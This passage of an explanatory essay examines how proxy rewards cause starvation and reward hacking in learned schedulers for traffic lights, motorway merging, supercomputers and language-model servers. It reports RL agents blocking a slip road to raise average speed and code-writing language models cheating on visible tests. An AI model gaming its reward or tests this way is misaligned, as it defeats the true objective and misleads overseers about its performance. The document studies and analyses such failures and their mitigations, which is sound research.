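where d is the number of steps a vehicle has waited so far. With α = 0, this is minus the number of vehicles waiting. Otherwise, a vehicle that waits w steps adds a total penalty of w + αw², because the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on add up to a square. With α = 2, a car that has waited 60 steps adds 239 to the penalty at the next count if d = 60, about as much as 80 cars that have just stopped.

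The operating-theatre reward also squared waiting times, but it left out patients who never had an operation. Here the penalty continues for as long as a car waits, so the agent cannot avoid it by never giving that car a green light.

Raeis and Leon-Garcia trained one agent with α = 0 and another with α = 2, a comparison missing from the hospital studies. The simulated junction had a busy major road and a minor road where cars arrived in bursts. The longest wait and the 95th percentile of waits were both much lower with α = 2.

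They also compared the fairer agent with two fixed rules. One changes the lights only when the number of cars waiting at red exceeds a threshold, so a lone car may have to wait for others to arrive. Waits on the minor road had a much longer tail under this rule. The other rule, max-pressure, gives green to the traffic whose queue is longest relative to the queues on the roads ahead. It did about as well as the fairer agent on the minor road, possibly because the bursts produced queues long enough to trigger a green light.

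Max-pressure did worse in *FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), a study of fixed rules at five junctions in Esslingen, Germany. Riehl and colleagues modified their own version of SCOOT and SCATS, two widely used adaptive systems that adjust green times according to how fully traffic uses them. One modification gives the busiest road less extra green when cars on the other roads have built up long waits. Another ends a green light early if a newly arrived car would otherwise face a long red, and returns the lost time in the next cycle. The table gives delays in seconds, averaged over 20 simulations.

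| Controller | Longest delay | Average delay | Median delay, main road | Median delay, side roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adaptive system | 878 | 127 | 115 | 138 |
| With accumulated waits | 852 | 114 | 98 | 129 |
| With early changes | 808 | 129 | 115 | 140 |
| Max-pressure | 1,247 | 145 | 133 | 164 |
| Fixed timings | 2,677 | 325 | 318 | 338 |

The benefits of the modifications are uncertain because the paper's results are inconsistent. In the overall results, early changes shortened the longest delay by 70 seconds and added about one second to the average driver's delay. But in the separate breakdown by road, the longest delay with early changes was more than 1,020 seconds on both kinds of road, which is impossible if the longest delay overall was 808 seconds.

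Max-pressure had longer delays than the standard system in both sets of results. Riehl and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on current queue lengths, which can leave some directions with almost no service. Yet when the results are broken down by road, its longest delay was higher on the main road (1,493 seconds) than on the side roads (1,298 seconds). The median delay shows more clearly that side roads were at a disadvantage.

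### Making queues more equal

Another method is to penalise differences between queues. Islam and Li (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, simulate 18 junctions in Colorado Springs where self-driving cars replace traffic lights. Each self-driving car near a junction decides whether to stop or go, and human drivers behind it have to follow. The reward encourages a car to go when traffic on its own approach has waited a long time. It also penalises collision risk and variance in queue length between approaches.

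Islam and Li measure starvation as the longest period during which the average wait on any approach stays above 60 seconds. When 90% of cars were self-driving, this period fell from 375 seconds with an earlier learned controller to 140 seconds with theirs. Their controller also cut the average wait over all vehicles by a third, to 3.7 seconds, yet the average wait on one approach still stayed above 60 seconds for more than two minutes.

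They credit the variance penalty with reducing starvation, but the penalty would not help a lone car. If one approach has five cars and another has one, the variance is 4. Letting a car go from the longer queue lowers it to 2.25, while letting the lone car go raises it to 6.25. The penalty therefore favours the longest queue, as the switch rule does. It may have helped neglected approaches where many cars had accumulated, but the new controller also had other rewards and more information about collision risk. Separating these effects would require training an agent without the variance penalty.

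A designer can also limit waits directly. *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (2025) limits how long a green can last and how many times in a row the lights can skip a stage. Suppose a green can last at most 60 seconds and the lights can skip a stage at most three times in a row. A car that has just missed its green then waits through at most four other greens, or four minutes plus the time the lights take to change. If the agent respects the limits, this holds for a lone car as well as for a long queue.

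### Priority for ambulances and buses

*Facilitating Emergency Vehicle Passage in Congested Urban Areas* (2025) describes EMVLight, a system that controls traffic lights to let ambulances through. Each junction has its own agent, whose reward depends on where the ambulance is. The system also chooses the ambulance's route, taking into account whether other vehicles have room to move aside.

*SIGMA* (2026) combines emergency response with queue length, waiting times and smooth signal changes. Operators can state priorities in ordinary language without redesigning the controller. Removing the emergency component substantially worsened the response to emergency vehicles, and removing the other objectives worsened traffic overall. With all objectives included, emergency response improved and performance for regular traffic remained competitive.

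Adam and Schmidtner (2026) measured how much bus priority delays other traffic. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority*, they trained agents for 13 simulated junctions based on US cities. Operators can set the weight on bus delay anywhere between 0 and 1 without retraining. The reward also includes a penalty when the worst-delayed tenth of other vehicles average more than 120 seconds of delay. The table shows how delays, in seconds, changed at three junctions when the bus weight rose from 0.3 to 0.7.

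| Junction | Buses | Other vehicles | Worst-delayed tenth of other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 16.6 to 11.3 | 10.1 to 12.3 | 57.9 to 61.5 |
| Los Angeles | 30.3 to 28.2 | 27.7 to 31.8 | 88.6 to 98.5 |
| Chicago | 36.4 to 32.9 | 57.4 to 65.3 | 165.0 to 198.0 |

All of these delays are shorter than under fixed timings, so other drivers still benefited from the new controller. But the delay that extra bus priority added for other vehicles varied widely. In New York, each bus saved 5.3 seconds and each other vehicle lost 2.2. If one vehicle in 50 is a bus, the other 49 lose a total of 108 seconds while the bus saves 5.3. The change then saves time overall only if a bus carries more than about 20 times as many people as the average car. The agent could not account for this, because Adam and Schmidtner left passenger numbers out of its state and reward.

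In Chicago, the worst-delayed tenth lost 33 seconds, while each bus saved 3.5 seconds. Adam and Schmidtner recommend reserving high bus weights for exceptional situations and lowering them if delays to other traffic exceed a set limit.

At another Chicago junction, the agent did worse than simpler methods. Fixed timings gave other vehicles an average delay of 70 seconds, while the agent's averages ranged from 81 to 283 seconds depending on the bus weight. Adam and Schmidtner had used this junction to tune their training settings.

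## Motorway merging: a good average and a car that never moves

Where a slip road joins a motorway without a traffic light, drivers on the main road slow a little and the joining car moves into a gap. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents to drive in a simulated merge, using the average speed of all cars as the proxy reward. The larger agents learned to stop on the slip road and stay there. Like queue length, average speed is a single figure for the whole system, and it can look good while one driver waits forever.

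Most cars in the simulation follow a standard model of human driving, in which drivers go as fast as they can and brake when the car ahead is too close. The agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars. Its state contains the position and speed of those cars and the cars directly in front of and behind them. The true objective is a short average commute with gentle acceleration. The proxy replaces commute time with average speed.

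### Why stopping one car raises the average

Suppose a stretch of motorway always has nine cars on the main road and one from the slip road. If cars from the slip road merge as they arrive, all ten travel at 80 km/h. If the first car from the slip road stops instead, the other nine travel at 100 km/h and the average across all ten is 90 km/h. An agent rewarded for average speed will therefore stop the car.

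If the stretch is 5 km long, each main-road driver saves 45 seconds. The driver stopped on the slip road and everyone stuck behind lose more time the longer the car stays there. The stopped car counts as a speed of 0 in the average whether it has waited a minute or an hour, but the average commute keeps getting longer.

Each further car that stops behind the first adds another speed of zero to the average. With two stopped cars the average is 82 km/h, but with three it is 75, so blocking the slip road no longer raises the average. With 90 cars on the main road, it would take 23 stopped cars to bring the average below 80. Blocking raises the average in Pan and colleagues' simulation because main-road cars greatly outnumber the others.

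A better reward in this example would be minus the number of stopped cars, which is 0 if everyone merges and −1 or lower if someone doesn't. *Z-Merge* (2025), a later design for learned merging, includes a similar term. This term penalises an agent for actions that lengthen the queue on the main road or in the acceleration lane, where joining cars pick up speed.

### Three kinds of misspecified reward

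Pan and colleagues divide faulty proxies into three kinds. A proxy with the wrong weights includes everything that matters but might, for example, penalize harsh acceleration too little. A proxy with the wrong concept substitutes one quantity for another, such as average speed for commute time or queue length for harm from delay. A proxy with the wrong scope measures only part of the system. If a city monitors speeds only on its main highways, a controller can improve the figures by pushing congestion onto local streets.

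They built nine such proxies in four simulations. They trained agents on each proxy, using neural networks of different sizes, and then scored the agents on the true objective. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
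| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Covid-19 restrictions | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No | No |
| Covid-19 restrictions | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid, a video game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
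| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

Small networks let the merging car join by slightly slowing the other cars. Networks above a certain size stopped the merging car instead, which raised average speed but sharply lowered the true reward. Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition. A researcher who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of this drop.

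The study also varied capability in other ways, because a bigger network isn't always a more capable agent. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the Covid-19 simulation, more accurate infection data slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that underweights smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not caused such a fall.

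Pan and colleagues also tested whether software could spot the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a small, trusted policy. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%. In the merge with average speed as the proxy, two detectors that averaged the differences over a whole run scored 53% and 55%. A third, which used the range of the differences, scored 71%, but it did worse than both of them in three of the four other tests.

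### What later studies found about capability

In 2022 Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as models grew, unless developers took countermeasures. Later studies of code-writing language models have had mixed results. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a size threshold, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model cheating at a rate of 8% and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters at 45–50%. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the true reward levelled off or fell when models began to cheat during training.

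Other results go against the prediction. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' performance on visible and hidden tests. The gap was smaller for stronger models but never disappeared. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant overall trend over time, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models.

The difference may arise because a strong coding model can pass the visible tests by writing a correct program, so greater ability gives it less need to cheat. In the merge, however, the highest average speed requires a stopped car, so an agent that gets better at maximising that speed will eventually stop one.

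### Comparing the agent with a reference policy

Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable proxy, which fitted the three-patient clinic, is very strict. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out that a proxy counts as unhackable under this definition only if it is the true reward on a different scale. Their own definition, published at a conference in 2025, starts from a reference policy, such as the way people already drive.

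It has two parts. A reward counts as a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy π, trained on the proxy, does worse on the true reward than the reference policy:

J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R)

Here R is the true reward and J is the average reward a policy earns, with later rewards discounted.

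For the merge, the reference policy imitates the simulated human drivers. When they drive, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so average speed is a reasonable proxy. The link breaks once an agent stops on a slip road indefinitely, which human drivers hardly ever do. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation between the same two measures, but they calculated it from runs by agents in training, and how well a proxy tracks the true objective depends on the policy controlling the cars.

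The clinic is another example. Suppose the reference policy treats the patients in the order A, B, C. Urgent patient A never waits, so the plain count and the weighted measure are equal in every minute and their correlation is 1. An agent trained on the count would switch to B, C, A, which is reward hacking because it raises the weighted total from 130 to 310. But if the reference order is C, B, A, the same switch lowers the total from 320 to 310 and counts as an improvement, even though A is still treated last.

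### A penalty for unfamiliar situations

Laidlaw and colleagues use the same idea to repair the training. Their agent maximises

J(π, proxy) − λ × √χ², with λ = σ × √(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under that policy. The term χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how differently the two policies divide their time among situations and actions. To calculate it, square the trained policy's share of time in each combination, divide by the reference policy's share, add up the results and subtract 1.

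Suppose we compare the two policies only by how often a car is stopped on the slip road, which is 1% of the time under the reference policy. If it is 2% of the time under the trained policy, √χ² is 0.1. If it is half the time, √χ² is 4.9. The agent therefore incurs a small penalty for small changes but a large one for blocking the slip road.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this gives a lower bound on the true improvement:

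true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

Both improvements are measured relative to the reference policy, each in standard deviations of its own reward. With r = 0.8, a proxy improvement of 1 and √χ² = 1.2, the true reward must have improved by at least 0.35. The bound applies only to policies that stick to things the reference policy sometimes does. So if the clinic's reference policy always treats A first, the bound does not apply to a policy that treats A last, even though the correlation is perfect.

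In practice, a second neural network learns to tell the two policies' driving apart, and the training program turns the network's output into a penalty at each step. The table gives the median true reward, in thousands, over five training runs. Values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference policy, imitating human drivers | −2.28 |
| Trained on the proxy without a penalty | −57.38 |
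| Trained with λ = 0.05σ | −54.35 |
| Trained with λ = 0.1σ | −1.35 |
| Trained with λ = 0.2σ | −1.15 |
| Trained with λ = σ | −1.85 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

With the best penalty, the agent achieved about five-sixths of the improvement over human-like driving that training on the true reward would bring. It still blocked the slip road when the penalty was a quarter as strong. At λ = 0.1σ the median was good, but results varied so much between runs that at least one of the five agents must have done very badly.

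The best value of λ is easy to pick from this table because the researchers could calculate the true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy usually cannot do.

### Training for the worst case

A method from April 2026 takes more account of uncertainty about the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has a given correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. They train the agent to do as well as possible on whichever of these functions is worst for it. Up to constants, this means maximising

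r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

where P is the agent's average proxy reward, rescaled so that the reference policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The formula resembles the earlier one, except that P² reduces the penalty. One way to understand this is that P² is the part of the change in behaviour that the proxy already measures. The correlation fixes how that part affects the true reward, so the worst case depends only on the rest.

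In the merging task, the new method's worst-case score was −268, compared with about −19,600 for Laidlaw and colleagues' method. But the reference policy scores 0 on this scale by construction, so the new method still had no guarantee of improving on human-like driving.

On the true reward, the earlier method scored −666, better than −750 for the new method and −1,004 for the reference policy. These figures are on a different scale from those in the table above. The new method gives up some performance on this objective to limit the damage if the true objective is something else.

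Liu and colleagues' method is also sensitive to the assumed correlation, r. They tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and the method beat the reference policy only at 0.3 and 0.4. The earlier method, with penalties calculated from the same nine values, beat the reference policy at seven of them. However, Liu and colleagues chose 0.3 using the worst-case score, which doesn't require knowing the true reward.

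### When the reference policy neglects someone

Both methods work in the merge because the simulated human drivers already let other cars in. Rewarding average speed does not protect the driver on the slip road, so that protection has to come from the reference policy. If the human drivers had blocked the slip road half the time, an agent that did the same would not be penalised for it.

A scheduler that stays close to a hospital's past practice would inherit that hospital's priorities in the same way. In the clinic whose reference order is C, B, A, A is always last. Treating A first would create situations that never occur under the reference policy, and the penalty discourages those most. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their bound cannot show an improvement that depends on such situations. Some English consultants treated patients out of clinical order to meet targets, and an agent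 trained to stay close to their records would tend to do the same.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method that does not need a reference policy. When an agent receives an unexpected reward, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. If the copy trained with the experience scores lower than the other by the agent's current estimate of what is valuable, the method discards the experience. Agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained on the true reward in four grid-based games and three simulated robot tasks.

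But the agent estimates value from proxy rewards, starting with a set of examples free of hacking. If a clinic rewarded the agent for a short queue, those examples would contain no information about urgency, so the agent would have no basis for rejecting a policy that leaves A until last.

Human judgments could supply the missing information. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a handwritten proxy by asking people which of two runs they prefer. On Pan and colleagues' benchmarks, this worked substantially better than learning a reward from preferences alone. For a hospital queue, the people comparing runs would need to see each patient's waiting time and urgency, because A's wait can differ greatly between two runs with the same average.

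## Computer clusters and language-model servers: large jobs that wait for months

A single job on a supercomputer may need thousands of machines at the same time, whereas a patient needs one clinician and a car needs one gap in the traffic. If small jobs always start as soon as the few machines they need are free, a large job may wait for months, even when the supercomputer has enough capacity for all the work.

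Supercomputers mostly run batch jobs, which users submit to a queue and which run without further input. Fan, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Agent for Scheduling in HPC*, explain that users state how many nodes (machines in the cluster) a job needs and how long it will take, and that the scheduler stops any job that runs past its stated time. The scheduler can therefore calculate the latest time at which each running job will release its nodes.

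### Reservation and backfilling

Suppose a cluster has ten nodes. At noon, one job is using five of them and will finish at 1 pm, and another is using the other five and will finish at 2 pm. A large job, L, needs all ten nodes for an hour. A steady supply of small jobs waits behind it, each needing five nodes for two hours.

If the scheduler fills nodes as soon as they are free, a small job starts at 1 pm and another at 2 pm. The first ends at 3 pm, and a third small job takes its place. Five nodes become free every hour, but ten are never free together, so L never starts.

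A reservation solves this. At 1 pm the scheduler selects L and finds only five free nodes. It calculates from the stated running times that all ten will be free at 2 pm. It reserves them from then on and starts no job that would still be running at 2 pm, so L starts then.

The reservation would leave five nodes idle between 1 pm and 2 pm. To reduce this waste, a backfilling scheduler searches the queue for a job that needs at most five nodes and will finish by 2 pm. A one-hour job can run before L without delaying it, but a two-hour job can't. Many supercomputers combine reservations and backfilling with first-come, first-served order, so the reservation always goes to the job at the head of the queue.

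L uses ten node-hours, the same as each small job, so the usual reason for serving it last, that finishing short tasks first shortens the queue faster, doesn't apply. But making room for L wastes five node-hours if no one-hour job is available to fill the gap. Compared with ignoring L, one more job then waits from 1 pm to 3 pm and during every second hour after that. An agent rewarded with minus the queue length would therefore do slightly better by never running L.

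### DeepRM and the weight of a long job

One of the first learned cluster schedulers was DeepRM, which Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested on a simulated cluster. Their main goal was a low average slowdown. A job's slowdown is the time from its arrival to its completion divided by its running time, so a two-hour job that waits two hours has a slowdown of 2. At each step the agent receives

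reward = −(sum over unfinished jobs of 1/T)

where T is the job's running time. Without discounting, the total is minus the sum of all slowdowns. To minimise average completion time instead, Mao and colleagues replace each 1/T with 1, which turns the reward into minus the number of unfinished jobs. DeepRM's main reward is therefore a weighted count in which a ten-hour job counts a tenth as much as a one-hour job.

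*On the impact of MDP design for Reinforcement Learning agents* (Cunha and Chaimowicz, 2021) gives an example with two processors and three jobs that take 2, 3 and 4 steps. If the longest job waits for the shortest to finish, the slowdowns are 1, 1 and 1.5, an average of 1.17. If the shortest job waits for the 3-step job instead, the average is 1.5, or 29% higher. The number of unfinished jobs, summed over all steps, is 11 in the first schedule and 12 in the second, a difference of 9%. Both rewards are better when the longest job waits, but the gap is larger with the slowdown reward.

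Mao and colleagues trained one agent on each reward and tested both with 30% more work than the cluster could handle.

| Reward | Average slowdown | Average completion time, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the sum of 1/T | 2.81 | 17.55 |
| Minus the number of unfinished jobs | 4.16 | 15.08 |

Each agent did best on the measure that matched its reward. In a separate test with 10% more work than the cluster could handle, the slowdown agent kept at least one job waiting in 23% of time steps even though the cluster had room for it. More than 99% of the jobs it held back were long. It had learned to keep resources free for small jobs that had not yet arrived, which is the opposite of a reservation. Mao and colleagues report averages over experiments of only 50 steps, which are too short to show whether any long job would have starved in continuous operation.

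In *RLScheduler*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2019) also reward an agent for low average slowdown, but only after it has scheduled a whole sequence of jobs. They count any running time under ten seconds as ten, because otherwise a one-second job that waits 100 seconds would have a slowdown of 101. This limits the influence of very short jobs, but long jobs still have little weight.

### Waits of up to 170 days on Theta

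Fan and colleagues built DRAS, a learned scheduler that can make reservations. They tested it in a simulator that replayed job records from Theta, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. The records covered about 122,000 jobs from 2018 and 2019. The researchers trained the agents on the first two months of records, checked them on the third, and tested them on the remaining 21. Theta had 4,360 nodes for ordinary jobs, and the smallest job it accepted used 128 nodes.

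DRAS picks one job from the 50 at the front of the queue. If the job fits, it starts, and the agent picks another. The first job that doesn't fit gets a reservation at the earliest possible time. The agent then chooses jobs to backfill the gap before that reservation, whereas the standard method takes the first one that fits.

There are two versions of DRAS, which use different learning algorithms. The table compares them with other schedulers.

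| Scheduler | Makes reservations | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served, with backfilling | Yes | 13 days |
| DRAS, policy-gradient version | Yes | 16 days |
| DRAS, deep Q-learning version | Yes | 20 days |
| Direct optimisation of the DRAS objective | No | About twice as long as DRAS |
| Largest job that fits | No | 95 days |
| Random choice among jobs that fit | No | 170 days |
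| Decima-PG, a learned scheduler | No | 170 days |

Decima-PG is a simplified version of Decima, an earlier learned scheduler for data-processing jobs that a cluster can split into parts. Jobs on Theta can't be split this way. Under Decima-PG, jobs that needed about 4,000 nodes waited as long as 170 days, while small jobs waited much less.

It would be easy to blame a reward that ignored waiting time, but the evidence points elsewhere. On Theta, the DRAS agents received

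reward = ⅓ × (average wait of the chosen jobs ÷ longest wait in the queue) + ⅓ × (average size of the chosen jobs ÷ total nodes) + ⅓ × (nodes in use ÷ total nodes)

The first two terms add up to 0.64 when the scheduler chooses the job that has waited longest and that job needs 4,000 nodes, but only 0.01 when it chooses a 128-node job that has just arrived. Fan and colleagues never say outright that Decima-PG had the same reward, but their set-up implies it, because they define one reward for Theta and use Decima-PG as the baseline to show what the two-stage design adds.

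If so, the reward strongly favoured large jobs and long waits, but Decima-PG could rarely act on it, because every job it ran started on nodes that were already free and 4,000 nodes were seldom free at once. Results from the other schedulers without reservations support this explanation. Random choice, which uses no reward, produced the same longest wait, and even a rule that always chose the largest job that fitted left some jobs waiting for 95 days.

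But the lack of reservations can't be the whole explanation. Direct optimisation also made no reservations and pursued the same objective as DRAS, yet its longest wait was only about twice that of DRAS. Decima-PG may not have learned to maximise its reward well, or its reward may have differed from that of DRAS after all.

Fan and colleagues did not train DRAS on queue length alone, so the study doesn't show whether reservations would prevent starvation under that reward. They might not, because only a job that the agent picks can get a reservation. The agent has to pick a job from a window of 50, so it could ignore at most 49 large jobs at a time.

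First come, first served had the lowest maximum wait but a high average wait. DRAS lowered the average by choosing better jobs to fill gaps in the schedule, but jobs with reservations waited slightly longer as a result. In the policy-gradient version of DRAS, backfilled jobs made up 84% of all jobs but only 34% of computing time, while jobs with reservations made up 8% of jobs and 55% of computing time. An average over jobs therefore gives little information about the jobs that used most of the computing time.

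Fan and colleagues set the reward for a second supercomputer, Cori, to minus the average of 1/t over the waiting jobs. Elsewhere they use t for both a job's estimated running time and its wait. If only one job is waiting and its t is one hour, the penalty is 1. If a job with a t of ten hours is waiting too, the penalty falls to (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55. The agent can therefore reduce its penalty by leaving a long job in the queue or, if t means the wait, a job that has already waited a long time. Fan and colleagues do not break down Cori's waits by job size, so it is unclear whether this happened.

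### Waiting time in both the state and the reward

Wang, Harwood and Rodriguez (2024), in *Deep Back-Filling*, trained an agent for a simulated cluster of 256 processor cores. The agent makes no reservations, but it can choose to start nothing until the next job arrives or finishes. In principle it can keep cores idle until a large job fits. The state includes how long each visible job has waited, and each time the clock moves forward the agent receives

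reward = −⅓ × (share of cores idle) − ⅓ × (queue length ÷ longest queue so far) − ⅓ × (total wait ÷ highest total wait so far)

The total wait is the combined time that the jobs now in the queue have spent there. A job that has waited ten hours adds ten times as much to it as one that has waited an hour. But the division keeps the last term from exceeding a third. If a single stuck job accounts for nearly all the waiting, the penalty is about a third whether the job has waited a week or a year.

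Wang and colleagues say that including waiting time in the state and the reward prevents starvation. They report average waits but not the longest wait, so readers can't check this. Each run also ends once the agent has started 1,000 jobs, even if others are still in the queue.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how starvation can persist under such a reward. Their agent sees only a fixed number of jobs. If these are the oldest in the queue, they may all be large jobs that don't fit, which leaves the agent with nothing to start. They therefore show it a mix of the oldest and newest jobs. With 20 visible jobs, this roughly halved both the average wait and the average queue length.

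When the agent saw only the ten newest jobs, the average wait was lower than with any other mix of ten. But the agent started fewer of the jobs that needed more than half the cluster. A large job that did not fit on arrival soon dropped out of view as newer jobs joined the queue. The reward still penalised its growing wait, but the agent could no longer choose it. Wang and colleagues warn against using this arrangement in a real system because large jobs could wait indefinitely.

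### Short requests first on language-model servers

Servers that run language models have a similar problem with long requests. A server first processes the user's prompt and then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Modern servers work on many requests together and admit new ones as others finish, but memory is limited, so some requests have to queue. A factual answer may take two seconds, while a long piece of writing may take a minute. The server can only estimate the length of an answer in advance.

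Serving the shortest requests first lowers the average delay, as it does in a clinic. *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (2025) warns that requests with long predicted answers can then wait indefinitely. The schedulers in the studies below follow handwritten rules instead of learning from a reward, although some use a trained model to predict lengths.

In *Quota-Based Aging for Prediction-Guided Scheduling in LLM Serving*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in a simulator. They replayed 100 stretches of request records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and compared four scheduling rules. The table gives waits in seconds.

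| Rule | Average wait | 99th percentile, short requests | 99th percentile, long requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Short requests first | 0.12 | 0.29 | 2.10 |
| Short first, but every overdue long request goes ahead | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Short first, with a quota for overdue long requests | 0.15 | 0.57 | 1.45 |

Putting short requests first cut the average wait by 31% but nearly tripled the 99th-percentile wait for long requests. Under the third and fourth rules, a long request is overdue once it has waited longer than 80% of earlier requests did. One of these rules lets every overdue request go ahead, which removed almost all of the reduction in average wait. The other uses a quota, admitting one overdue long request after every five short ones, and kept about 60% of the reduction.

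Wrong predictions, like triage errors, can make some requests wait much longer without changing the average wait much. In a test with artificial requests, Zhang and colleagues labelled 40% of long requests as short. Under the short-first rule, the average wait rose only from 0.83 to 0.91 seconds, but the 99th percentile for long requests rose from 11 to 17 seconds. When they labelled 5% of short requests as long, the 99th percentile for short requests rose from 1.2 to 7 seconds.

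### Why load matters

Load is the work that arrives in a given time as a share of what the server can do in that time. If short requests always go first and load is below 100%, the server eventually finishes the short requests and reaches a long one. Zhang and colleagues use an approximation in which long requests then wait 1/(1 − load) times as long as short ones, on average. The ratio is 5 at 80% load, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. At 100%, the formula no longer gives a finite wait.

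Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, tested a server at about 99% load. Nine in ten requests had answers of about 100 tokens, and the rest had answers of about 6,000. Their scheduler, UniBoost, subtracts a bonus from each request's arrival time and serves the request with the lowest result. The bonus is larger for requests that have received little processing so far. If a new request has a bonus of 20 seconds and an older one has 5, the new one goes first only if it arrived less than 15 seconds later, so later arrivals can't overtake the older request forever.

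The table shows the time in seconds from the arrival of long requests to the last token of the answer. The last column is the 99th percentile of the time they spent interrupted by the server.

| Scheduler | Average | 99th percentile | Longest | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniBoost | 88.5 | 200.5 | 245.9 | 9.1 |
| Sarathi, which takes requests in turn | 88.5 | 199.7 | 205.5 | 6.6 |
| Shortest first | 88.4 | 206.9 | 253.9 | 13.3 |
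| Shortest remaining first | 88.3 | 196.5 | 246.3 | 18.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that no scheduler starved long requests. They define starvation as a trend of later long requests taking longer than earlier ones, and they found an increase of only about 0.0003 seconds per request, or three seconds over 10,000 requests. This test would detect a growing backlog but could miss a single stuck request. However, none of the longest times exceeded 254 seconds, which rules out a stuck request too.

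The test is less demanding than a load of 99% suggests. Average times for both long and short requests were almost the same under all four schedulers, so the order of service can't have mattered much. This is probably because the server worked on many requests at once, so some request was always about to finish and new ones could start quickly. The shortest-first scheduler probably also had protection against starvation, as it did in Li and colleagues' main experiments.

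Above 100% load, waits grow for as long as the overload lasts, and the order of service determines which requests wait longest. Suppose short requests take up 60% of a server's capacity and long ones would need another 50%. Every hour, six minutes of work is left over. After eight hours the backlog is 48 minutes of work, and under first come, first served, a new request of either kind waits 48 minutes. If short requests go first, they hardly wait, but the backlog is then all long requests. These get only 40% of the server's time, so a new long request waits two hours. If short requests alone filled the server, long ones would never be served, just as the least urgent patients got no treatment in Lee and Lee's overloaded emergency department.

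A load below 100% doesn't protect large jobs on a supercomputer in the same way. Theta had enough capacity for the jobs in its records, since it had completed them with longest waits similar to those under DRAS. The 170-day waits arose because a job that needs 4,000 nodes at once can't use spare capacity that is scattered over time and across nodes.

### Promoting requests that have waited too long

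Several recent schedulers raise the priority of long requests as they wait. *Chimera* (2026) counts how many scheduling rounds have skipped a request, and moves the request ahead of all ordinary ones when the count exceeds a threshold. In *Fairness-Aware and Latency-Controllable Scheduling for Chunked-Prefill LLM Serving* (2026), priority rises gradually, and operators can set how much weight waiting time has relative to request length.

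*Clairvoyant* (Sundaresan, 2026) describes a limit on waiting time for small servers that handle one request at a time. Short requests normally go first, but a request that has waited three times as long as a short request takes to process moves to the front. In a test at 80% load, the 99th percentile of waits for long requests was 190 seconds with the limit and 195 seconds under first come, first served. Without the limit, the longest wait was over 300 seconds. The test had only 30 requests, so one or two long ones determine these figures.

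A wait of 190 seconds is far longer than three short requests take, although Sundaresan calls the limit a deterministic upper bound on delay. A request that reaches the limit moves to the front of the queue, but it still has to wait for the current request to finish and for any others that passed the limit earlier. If an overload lasts long enough, every request passes the limit before its turn, and the scheduler serves whichever has waited longest, which is the same as first come, first served. This protects long requests but removes the advantage for short ones, and everyone's wait still grows unless the operator turns requests away or adds servers.

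The schedulers of Li, Zhang, Sundaresan and their colleagues account for a request's length and waiting time, but not its urgency. A question about whether a child has swallowed a dangerous dose of medicine gets the same priority as an equally short question about a film. If the medicine question needs a longer answer, it waits behind the film question.

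## How the proxy fails across the cases

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to collapse when people try to use them for control. This describes only some of the failures in hospitals, on roads and in computer clusters, because queue counts often contained no information about urgency even before schedulers were trained to reduce them.

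### Four ways for a measure to break

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failures.

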